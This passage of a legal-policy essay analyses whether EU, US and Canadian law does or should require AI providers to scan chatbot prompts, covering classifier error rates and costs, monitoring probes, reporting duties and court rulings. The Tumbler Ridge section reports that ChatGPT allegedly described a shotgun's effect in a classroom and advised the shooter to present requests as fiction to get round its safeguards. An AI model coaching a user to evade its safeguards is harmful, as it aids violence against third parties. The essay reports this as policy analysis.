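According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers with a "safety margin" that blocks many requests it knows are probably benign, because it considers a missed danger worse than a frustrated user. After the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A scanning law that fined providers for missed misuse but not for false flags would push all of them to flag more harmless requests.

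Language can also affect who is flagged. OpenAI acknowledged in its DSA report for 2024 that its earlier moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. Its replacement, introduced in September 2024, improved in 98% of the languages tested and performed better in German and Polish than the old model had in English. But the report gives the gain as a 42% improvement on a combined measure of accuracy and gives no error rate for any language, so a Polish user cannot tell whether a false flag is more likely in Polish than in English. An EU scanning law would have to work in 24 official languages, so legislators would need error rates for each one, measured on real traffic.

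Scanning would also deter some people from asking questions, even if they were never flagged. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by American intelligence. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because the Wikipedia readers had just learned of secret government surveillance, whereas chatbot users have accepted terms that allow some scanning. A legal duty to scan might therefore change their behaviour less, though the prospect of being reported to the police might change it more. False-positive rates don't measure this effect, because they cover only the prompts people submit.

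### From a refused answer to a police report

The harm from 490,000 false flags a day would depend on what the provider does with them. If it only withholds an answer, the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Fable 5's approach is milder still, because the user gets an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic's 0.05% was a refusal rate, and it seems low enough when a flag leads only to a refusal. Under the full scanning law, the same flag would lead to a report.

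Human review corrects many of the automated scan's errors, but it is more intrusive. OpenAI relies on reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The surrounding conversation can supply both, so a reviewer may have to read much more than the flagged prompt to clear an innocent user.

A closed account can cost someone their saved work and a tool they need for their job. Evidence on mistakes at this stage comes mainly from appeals. In the Commission's figures for 2024, Google restored 19 of the 216 accounts whose owners complained about a suspension over abuse material, and Yubo restored none of 31. Across all online platforms and all kinds of content, 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years were overturned, according to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe. Like Anthropic's appeal figures,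 these do not give an error rate for bans in general. Counts of sanctions can also mislead. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under suspensions of service, which overstates how many people lost access.

Reports to the police are much rarer. OpenAI made about 200 between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Its transparency page doesn't give the number of conversations staff read or flags they dismissed, so outsiders cannot work out what share of flags staff uphold. That share must be tiny if OpenAI's systems flag anything close to 0.05% of prompts.

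The full scanning law would let a provider forward every flag unreviewed. At 500,000 flags a day, the provider would need 40 days to match the 19.85 million reports that NCMEC received worldwide in 2024. The police already struggle with the volume of reports. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that officers had not prioritised, some of them from 2018. In Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, while the cases that police opened fell by 15%. Several reports can concern one suspect, so the Danish figures don't measure error, but they suggest that more reports need not lead to more investigations. False reports would also harm victims, because officers would take longer to reach the real reports.

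### Do cheap classifiers answer the cost objection?

Scanning now takes far less computing than it did. Anthropic estimates that its current system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Most of the saving comes from the probe, which reuses numbers that the model has already produced. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each fragment of text, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, also reports that probes performed better than language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing 8% of cases to a larger model reduced errors further, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

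In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), sorting 1,000 texts cost about half a cent with a small classifier and about $10 with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. At those prices, scanning a billion prompts a day would cost $5,000 a day with the classifier or $10 million with GPT-4o. Only the order of magnitude is useful, because prices have changed since and the texts were chatbot refusals, which are easier to sort than dangerous prompts. But if 100 million people sent those billion prompts, the classifier would cost well under a cent per user per month, compared with the half a euro that the Brussels judge in *Scarlet* had accepted.

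Human review is far more expensive. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each of 500,000 flags a day, the provider would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts each day. The law could not easily drop human review, because the Court has required a person to re-examine automated matches before the authorities act against anyone. The provider could save money by raising the classifier's threshold, but it would miss more misuse.

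A company that already runs classifiers for hundreds of millions of users could probably afford all this. It could object more persuasively to having to maintain the system permanently and meet someone else's specification. Anthropic's experience suggests that maintenance takes substantial work. The company rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of the launch, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the two-stage system. But this objection is weaker than Scarlet's because Anthropic took on the work voluntarily.

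For a small provider, the cost of scanning would depend much less on the price of computing than on whether it can get an accurate classifier. A company with ten employees might receive one million prompts a day, including, on the same assumptions, ten cases of misuse. Llama Guard would catch nearly all ten but would also flag 30,000 innocent prompts. At two minutes per prompt, the company would need 125 full-time reviewers. A classifier that flagged only 0.05% of prompts would produce 500 flags a day, and the company would need two reviewers.

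A small company that runs an open model on its own servers might be able to build a probe, because it can read the model's activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found in preliminary tests on one such model that probes outperformed both general language models used as monitors and specialised safety models. But a good probe also needs training data, expert advice and thorough testing, which cost about as much for a thousand users as for a hundred million. For the first constitutional classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for weaknesses and offered rewards of up to $15,000. A company that buys access to someone else's model usually can't read the activations, so it would have to rely on its supplier or run a separate classifier.

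A government could lower these costs by providing a tested classifier free of charge, or by requiring large companies to share theirs. The chat service Discord has already published its own tool for detecting abuse images. The small company would still have to pay its reviewers and accept a threshold that others had chosen for different users. The legislature could instead exempt small providers, which would remove most of the cost objection. But dangerous users could then move to the exempt services, and preventing that was the main reason for making the duty universal.

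## What does EU legislation already ask of AI providers?

As of December 2026, no EU law requires AI providers to scan every prompt. The EU came closest with a 2022 proposal to make messaging and hosting services search for child sexual abuse material, but the member states have since dropped compulsory scanning from their version. The laws that apply to chatbots mostly require providers to achieve certain results. For example, a developer must reduce the risk that its model will help someone build a biological weapon, which may be hard without checking what users type.

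| Law | Does it apply to chatbots? | What it means for scanning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed regulation on child abuse material | Perhaps, to stored files | Still under negotiation; nobody now proposes compulsory scanning of all users |
| Temporary regulation on scanning messages | Only where people talk to each other | Permits scanning |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, to the most capable models | Makes screening hard to avoid on hosted models |
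| AI Act, ban on "nudification" tools | Yes, if they produce images, video or audio | Makes some checks hard to avoid on hosted tools |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Yes, to ChatGPT | Leaves scanning as one option among several |
| DSA, Article 7 | Yes, if the provider is an intermediary | Protects voluntary searches for illegal content |
| DSA, Article 18 | Yes, if the provider is a host | Requires reports but no search |

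### Scanning orders for child abuse material

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed "detection orders". A court or an independent national authority could issue one to a messaging or hosting service if there was a significant risk that people would use the service for child abuse. The service would have to search its users' messages or files for known abuse images, new ones, or grooming. An order could cover encrypted messages and last up to two years, or one year for grooming.

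This was much narrower than the full scanning law because it concerned one kind of crime, and every order needed evidence of risk, outside approval and an end date. The EU's data protection authorities still warned in July 2022 that the orders could lead in practice to indiscriminate scanning of almost everyone's communications, and they wanted grooming detection removed. The Council's Legal Service, which advises the member states' governments, took a similar view of orders covering messages in April 2023. It said an order would expose the messages of everyone on the service, including people with no link to child abuse, and so risked violating the essence of the right to privacy. It suggested limiting orders to people whom the authorities had reasonable grounds to connect with an offence.

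Neither opinion binds a court, and both mainly concerned messages between people. But if a two-year order against one risky service is probably unlawful, a government would struggle to defend a permanent duty on every AI provider. The government would have to show that a conversation with a chatbot deserves much less protection than a message to a friend.

Parliament and the Council both moved away from the Commission's plan. Parliament decided in 2023 that orders should need a judge's approval, have a time limit and be a last resort. The Council's position, agreed on November 26, 2025, dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

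The Council and Parliament have since disagreed about whom services may scan. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described a choice between letting services scan all their users voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects. The Council favours voluntary scanning, while Parliament wants any search to target specific people. A sixth round of political talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

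*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) gives the fullest account of the current positions, drawing on a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18. At least nine governments want services to be allowed to scan for known and new child sexual abuse images and for grooming. Parliament would allow scanning only for known images and with prior approval. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and are due to meet again on December 8.

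### Permission to scan messages

While these talks continue, a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive allows messaging services to scan voluntarily. Talks on prolonging an earlier exception failed on March 16, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and that exception lapsed on April 3. The legislature therefore had to pass a new regulation in July, which is valid until April 3, 2028, though Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) presents it as an extension.

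The European Union's new *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) permits scanning but does not require it. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. Services must publish their error rates and may keep data on a suspected case for at most 12 months. A person must confirm the suspicion before a service reports grooming or new abuse images. Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to possible abuse, but it must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content".

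AI providers' classifiers would have trouble meeting this rule on text. To decide whether a question about a toxin is a request for weapons help, a program has to work out what the question is about. If the EU applied the same standard to prompts, it would rule out the classifiers that are best at distinguishing a chemist from someone who wants to poison people.

However, the regulation applies only to services for communication between people, such as messaging and webmail. Like the ePrivacy Directive itself, it therefore probably doesn't cover a one-to-one chat with a model, so an AI provider wouldn't need the permission or have to meet its conditions. If a man describes abusing a child in an unencrypted message to a friend, the messaging service may scan the message only under the conditions above, whereas a chatbot provider would only have to comply with the GDPR when scanning the same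 words.

A permanent regulation could apply more broadly, because the 2022 proposal also covers hosting services, as defined in the DSA. Files that a user keeps in a chatbot account probably fit that definition, but a prompt that the provider deletes after answering probably doesn't. If the final text allows orders that require matching stored files against known abuse images, an AI provider could receive such an order.

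### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to chatbots more directly. Its strictest rules for developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A small company that only runs someone else's open model generally has none of these duties.

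Article 55 doesn't mention prompts. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply with the article. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

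This covers much less than "misuse" does in the full scanning law. For example, a man who plans to stab a colleague is not a systemic risk in the Act's sense. Even for some widespread harms, developers have considerable discretion. Seck and Maier (2026) criticise the Code in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* for letting developers decide whether to treat child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as risks that they must assess and mitigate.

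The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, releasing it in stages, and monitoring or filtering its inputs and outputs. Because these are only examples, a developer may omit prompt filters if its other safeguards make the risk acceptable. After release, signatories must keep gathering evidence about the risks. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, paying people to find faults, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and logging prompts and answers in ways that protect privacy.

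Incident reporting starts after harm has happened. For example, the Code gives signatories ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They are expected to look for incidents in police and media reports, among other sources. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, not to the police.

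A report should also explain what caused the harmful output, including the prompts that led to it. A provider that deletes prompts immediately may be unable to do this. The Code therefore gives providers a reason to store conversations, although it doesn't require them to store every user's.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July but left developers free to choose how they comply. Its preamble confirms that developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but that signing it creates no legal presumption of compliance. A developer that rejects the Code can use other adequate means.

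Two provisions in Article 2 of the Act limit how broadly regulators can interpret Article 55. Article 2(5) preserves the rules on intermediaries' liability in Chapter II of the DSA. This most naturally includes the ban on general monitoring, because the ban is in that chapter, titled "Liability of providers of intermediary services", although a government might argue that it is not strictly a rule about liability. To the extent that a chatbot provider is an intermediary, the AI Office therefore can't treat "mitigate" as an order to monitor everyone. Article 2(7), which the Omnibus reworded, also keeps data protection law and the confidentiality of communications in force, so a developer can't use the AI Act as an excuse for breaching them.

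Article 55 also concerns the model more than the product around it. *Beyond Intermediaries* (Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) illustrates this with chatbots that encourage self-harm. Developers can test a model's responses and add filters, but warning the user, interrupting the service and calling the emergency services are functions of the application. By the same logic, a duty to report individual users to the police would need a legal basis outside Article 55.

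### The ban on nudification tools

The AI Act's newest prohibition comes closer to mentioning scanning. It follows a scandal in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reportedly produced thousands of sexually explicit images of women and children at users' request. According to *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026), X at first warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The EU legislature decided to hold providers responsible as well.

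The prohibition took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce child abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies may not put a system made for this purpose on the EU market. A general-purpose tool is also banned if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia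 still had no proper enforcement framework.

The preamble lists safeguards a provider could use, including clean training data, refusal training, checks on prompts while the system runs, content classifiers and abuse detection. The article itself requires safeguards that reliably prevent the banned output and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. It does not require the provider to search every conversation for misuse.

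In practice, a company that hosts an image generator will probably check requests, images or both. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, advises providers to prioritise classifiers for both inputs and outputs. If a boy uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks the tool to undress her, the provider can screen his request or check the finished image and withhold it. Checking the image is less intrusive because the provider does not have to infer the boy's intentions, and it would catch the same result however he worded the request.

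The law still requires distinctions that a filter can't easily make. Before the ban became law, Seck and Maier pointed out that it would not necessarily cover images of women in bikinis, although Grok had made many of these. An intimate image is also lawful if the person in it has consented, which a filter can't tell from the image. According to the preamble, only tools intended for such images are expected to have a reliable way of collecting consent, so most general chatbots will presumably refuse to make them. Refusing would block some lawful images, but it would spare providers from verifying people's identities, which Seck and Maier considered a particular risk for sex workers.

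The developer of a downloadable model has to comply without seeing any prompts. It can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. Under the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system, for example as open source. This is good evidence that the ban does not legally require scanning.

The legislature's justification for the ban also suggests that it did not mean to impose a duty to search everyone's prompts. The preamble defends the ban as a justified limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and that passage lists privacy and data protection only among the rights that the ban protects. If the legislature had meant to impose such a duty, it would also have needed to justify the interference with users' privacy. Elsewhere, the preamble says that any tracking and reporting of misuse must comply fully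 with EU privacy and data protection law.

### Systemic risks on ChatGPT

ChatGPT has been designated a very large online search engine, so the DSA's rules on systemic risk now also apply to it. According to Slaughter and May (2026), OpenAI will have to assess these risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

The risks listed in Article 34 include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors. A prompt that only OpenAI receives hardly spreads illegal content. But Article 34 also covers risks "from the use made of" a service, so OpenAI may have to consider the risk that people use ChatGPT to prepare attacks.

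Under Article 35, OpenAI must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, and consider their effect on fundamental rights. It could change the product's design, adjust its moderation, or test and adapt its algorithms. Yaşar argued that X's duties extended to Grok, and to the model behind it, if Grok counted as a "related system" of the social network. The same argument would extend OpenAI's duties from web search to ordinary chat. OpenAI might still not have to search chats, because it could adapt the model by retraining it.

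For ChatGPT, the DSA's risk assessments take priority over the AI Act's. The Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation and audits the "first point of entry" for an AI system that is itself a very large search engine, though the AI Office can still investigate the system afterwards. The AI Act's preamble also presumes that a model built into such a service meets the Act's rules on systemic risk, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Helping a user with a nerve agent in a private chat might be such a risk, since lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly to address what platforms spread to the public.

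### Searching by choice and reporting by duty

Article 7 of the DSA protects intermediaries that voluntarily search for illegal content, but only if they search diligently and in good faith. According to the preamble, this includes acting proportionately and taking reasonable steps to make automated tools reliable enough to minimise errors. Providers still need a lawful ground under data protection law to process what their users write, because Article 7 does not supply one.

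Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting provider that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. This applies whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. According to the preamble, the DSA gives hosts no legal basis for profiling their users to identify possible crimes.

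If chatbot providers are hosts of saved conversations, the reporting duty in Article 18 may be stricter than their own policies. OpenAI refers cases to the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk. Suppose one of its reviewers reads a saved chat in which a user in Lyon explains how he will poison his brother after their father dies. The father is in good health, so the danger is not imminent. Article 18 still seems to require a report, because the crime only has to be likely.

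The article doesn't settle whether a classifier's flag alone makes a provider "aware". If a flag were enough, a provider with hundreds of thousands of flags a day might have to report nearly all of them to the police, including flagged conversations about novels and chemistry homework. A court would probably require more, such as evidence that someone at the company had read the conversation.

This arrangement gives hosts a reason not to search, because the more they find, the more they must report, and they risk a penalty if they fail to. Supporters of compulsory scanning could reasonably call this a gap in the law, but the legislature left it deliberately because a duty to look for such crimes would conflict with the ban on general monitoring.

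### Does a duty to reduce risk become a duty to monitor?

A law can lead companies to scan without ordering them to. De Cock raised this objection to the draft Code's copyright rule, and opponents of the Council's position on child abuse material raise a similar one. According to the report that Tsai quotes, the Council's text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scan "voluntarily", which would make scanning a business expectation.

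The penalties are large enough to make this plausible. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA, and 3% or €15 million, whichever is greater, for breaches of Article 55 of the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that only individuals can be criminally liable in Germany, so if a company's model generates abuse images, prosecutors would look to its legal representative. That person's liability would normally depend on intent, but the quality of the company's content moderation may affect the assessment, as might the AI Act's standards.

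The objection also has a legal basis. In *Poland*, the Court looked at what the directive required in practice, and Recital 30 of the DSA explicitly rules out general monitoring obligations, "de jure" or "de facto". A regulator therefore can't avoid the ban simply by fining a company for bad results instead of ordering it to scan.

Regulators usually reply that the provider chooses how to comply. In *Poland*, the Court relied on the fact that nobody defending the directive could name an alternative to automatic filters. This suggests testing whether the provider's choice is real by asking if it can meet the duty without examining everyone's prompts.

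By this test, the DSA leaves OpenAI a real choice. OpenAI can redesign features, retrain the model, restrict what minors can do or improve user reporting. The nudification ban gives providers of hosted services fewer options, but they can check finished images without scanning the rest of the conversation.

The reply is weakest for Article 55 and the most capable hosted models. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers raised an early model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from 14% to more than 95%. Later models may resist such attacks better without classifiers. But while a gap of roughly this size remains, the AI Office is unlikely to accept refusal training alone as adequate protection against biological weapons. A developer could check only the answers, but it would still be examining every conversation. If developers learned to remove the dangerous knowledge during training, they would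 have a real alternative to scanning, and the objection would be much weaker.

Even here, providers are under pressure to do something milder than the full scanning law would require. A classifier that withholds dangerous answers is enough to reduce the risk, and the provider doesn't have to report anyone. The provider can also exempt vetted laboratories, change the classifier's threshold, or stop using it once something better is available.

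Indirect pressure to scan can nevertheless leave users with fewer safeguards than an explicit duty would. Article 55 lacks the kind of safeguards that led the court to uphold the copyright filters in *Poland*, so a toxicologist whose questions a classifier keeps blocking has no way to complain under it. However, the GDPR gives people a right to object when a company processes their data for its own legitimate interests, but not when a legal obligation requires the processing. Article 55 is probably too vague to count as a legal obligation to scan, so users keep the right to object, although a provider with compelling reasons can override the objection.

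Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to override the provider's choice by requiring mitigation measures when an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk. If it told OpenAI to run a weapons classifier on every prompt, OpenAI could invoke Article 8 of the DSA, at least for the prompts it stores. But a company that already runs such classifiers would gain little from suing, so a challenge is more likely to come from a provider that has promised its customers not to inspect what they write.

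## What have lawmakers outside the EU required?

The United States and Canada have no equivalent of the EU's ban on general monitoring, so their legislatures could order AI providers to scan prompts. Neither country has enacted a full scanning law. Lawmakers in both have instead written separate rules on searching, responding to users in crisis, and reporting what providers find.

### Reporting without searching

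Since 2008, section 2258A of the US criminal code has required online providers to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the clearing house that receives OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. According to the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, the duty begins when a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. Reporting an offence that someone seems to be planning is optional. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

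The section expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or the content of their communications, or to look for evidence of offences. In 2018 Congress changed the wording of this last exclusion from "seek" to "search, screen, or scan for", which closely describes hash-matching and classifiers.

An AI provider that never checks uploaded images will therefore rarely have anything to report. Like the DSA's duty to report threats to life, the statute depends on companies checking voluntarily. Congress could get more reports by requiring hash-matching, but that might make the resulting evidence harder to use in court.

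### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and a search usually needs a warrant to be reasonable. The amendment applies to the government and its agents, but not to a company acting on its own initiative. If officials violate it, a court may exclude the evidence they found.

In *United States v. Ackerman*, Neil Gorsuch (2016), then a federal appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, had to decide which side of this line NCMEC falls on. The email provider AOL ran a hash-matching filter based on abuse images its employees had already seen. The filter matched one of four images in an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and sent everything to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and looked at all four images without a warrant.

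The appeals court held that this was a government search. NCMEC has law enforcement powers that no private person has, including the right to knowingly receive and view abuse images, and federal law requires providers to report to it. Gorsuch added that even if NCMEC were private, it had acted as the government's agent.

For that second point, Gorsuch relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Skinner* (1989). Federal rules in that case required private railway companies to test some employees for drugs and permitted them to test others. The government conceded that the compulsory tests turned the companies into its agents. The Court held that even the optional tests did so, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them.

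A law that ordered AI providers to scan every prompt would resemble the compulsory tests, because providers would be searching every user's prompts for the government without a warrant or suspicion. A defendant could ask the court to exclude the flagged conversation, and perhaps any evidence the police found because of it. Compulsory scanning could therefore make it harder to convict the people it caught. Courts would be much less likely to exclude evidence from a voluntary scan.

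However, a search by the government's agent is lawful if it is reasonable. In *Skinner* the Supreme Court upheld the warrantless tests because their purpose was to keep the railways safe, not to prosecute staff. A government could argue that preventing a nerve gas attack is also a safety purpose, but that would be hard to defend if the law led to reports to the police.

The government could also rely on the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a company such as a bank. Gorsuch did not decide whether the doctrine covers email, and a later ruling in the same case, the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), lists this among the hard questions that remained. The doctrine fits chatbots better than email, because a user addresses a prompt to the company itself, much as a customer sends a payment instruction to a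 bank. Gorsuch also thought it could matter how regularly AOL looked at emails and whether its users knew. OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that they check conversations, so their voluntary scanning may have weakened the constitutional objection to compulsory scanning.

*Ackerman* also matters where scanning stays voluntary. Officials may repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. NCMEC's analyst went further by opening the email and three images that AOL's filter had not matched. If an AI provider forwards a conversation that only a classifier has scored, the officer who opens it may be the first person to read it. The full scanning law allows reports without human review, so it would open a great many cases to the objection that the officer needed a warrant.

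A provider can invoke the EU's ban, Article 8 of the DSA, before it has scanned anyone's prompts, whereas a Fourth Amendment challenge typically comes from a defendant after the search. Users whose prompts a classifier scanned but did not flag would probably never know they had anything to complain about.

### Chatbots that have to notice a crisis

The states have been much more active than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. By September, 12 states had passed laws on "companion chatbots", which most of the laws define as bots that seem human and keep up a relationship with the user over time. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in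 2027. Five, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation. As written, that includes ChatGPT and Claude, although nearly all the laws exempt bots for business purposes.

All 12 laws require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and for referring the user to a crisis service. Most prohibit operators from offering a chatbot without such a protocol. Several laws extend the protocol to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards other people. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the operator must draw on clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being referred to a crisis service.

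An operator has to check every message from every user, rather than a sample, because a teenager may mention suicide halfway through a chat about homework. This is the "active observation" of everything that the Court of Justice objected to in *Netlog*. It would also fail the test in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, because the operator has to interpret what each person means rather than look for specified text. An EU member state that copied one of these laws could therefore expect a legal challenge wherever the ban covers a chatbot's conversations.

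In practice, though, these laws can intrude far less than the full scanning law. The model already processes each message, so a developer can train it to answer a suicidal one with a helpline number. California's SB 243, for example, requires a notice that refers the user to a crisis line. This can be done without a separate classifier, a human reader or a report to the police. The notice goes to the person the law is meant to protect, who remains free to ignore it.

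The rules on repeated signs are more demanding because the chatbot has to keep track of earlier signs. It already does this within a single conversation, but to recognise someone who comes back a week later, the operator would have to keep a record that this person had been suicidal, which is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data.

The laws that extend to violence come closest to the full scanning law because they require the operator to look for violent intent in every conversation. Defendants could also use them to revive the argument from *Skinner*. If a chatbot detects a threat because state law requires it to, and the company then chooses to tell the police, the defendant could argue that the state ordered the search. The company would reply that the state ordered only a referral to a crisis service and that calling the police was its own decision. *Skinner* gives the defendant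 some support because the Court in that case treated even optional tests as the government's.

### Age checks and their critics

New York's newest chatbot law, S9051B, bars chatbots from telling minors that they are human, claiming a romantic relationship with them, encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents, or promoting suicide or self-harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28 and that it takes effect on January 1. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

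These rules mostly govern answers, so a company can go a long way towards meeting them through training and testing, without searching what children write. New York has thus limited the need to monitor conversations, but more people have to disclose their age, and possibly their identity. The restrictions also apply to every user whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who wants the restricted features must prove their age. Companies must offer at least one method that doesn't rely solely on government ID, and they must delete the age data after use.

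An industry group warned that the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools. Hochul answered that no company should be selling children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pose as "their friend or more". Stanciuc reports that she also pointed to the case of Adam Raine, a California boy who confided in ChatGPT before he took his own life at 16. His parents campaigned for the law.

Civil liberties groups have taken different sides on chatbot bills. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for EFF, criticises a bill in Congress as a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers may use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports a New Jersey bill that would make chatbot companies liable for harm. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* quotes the group's reason, that the major companies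 "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits". The headline, which comes from the website Reclaim the Net, points to a problem with EPIC's position, because a company that is liable for what its chatbot says to a suicidal user has a strong reason to monitor all users, even if the statute never mentions monitoring.

### What OpenAI had found before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. Investigators learned that the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

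After the shooting, OpenAI said that its abuse detection had identified the account in June 2025, about eight months earlier, and that it had banned the user. The company had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Nobody can be sure of that, since it depends on what the police would have done with the information. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging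 B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The case gives little support to compulsory scanning. OpenAI was already doing what a duty to scan would have required, and its search had worked, at least in June 2025, but banning the account did not stop the shooter. A duty to report what it had found might have made a difference, provided that the threshold for reporting was lower than OpenAI's own.

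The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) relays claims by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom. The chatbot also reportedly advised the shooter to present requests as fiction to get round its safeguards. If so, it also needed better refusal training, which doesn't require scanning anyone's prompts.

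### Canada's Bill C-34

The federal government introduced its online safety bill on June 10, four months after the shooting. It is not yet law. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November, and the responsible minister has since said he is open to amendments.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) treats reporting separately from searching. Under section 12, nothing in the proposed act requires an operator to "proactively search content" to identify harmful content. Under section 17, a new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when an operator *should* notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is much lower than an imminent and credible risk,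 and OpenAI's discovery in June 2025 might well have met it. But the section does not require operators to follow the guidelines, so a company in OpenAI's position could still decide not to notify the RCMP.

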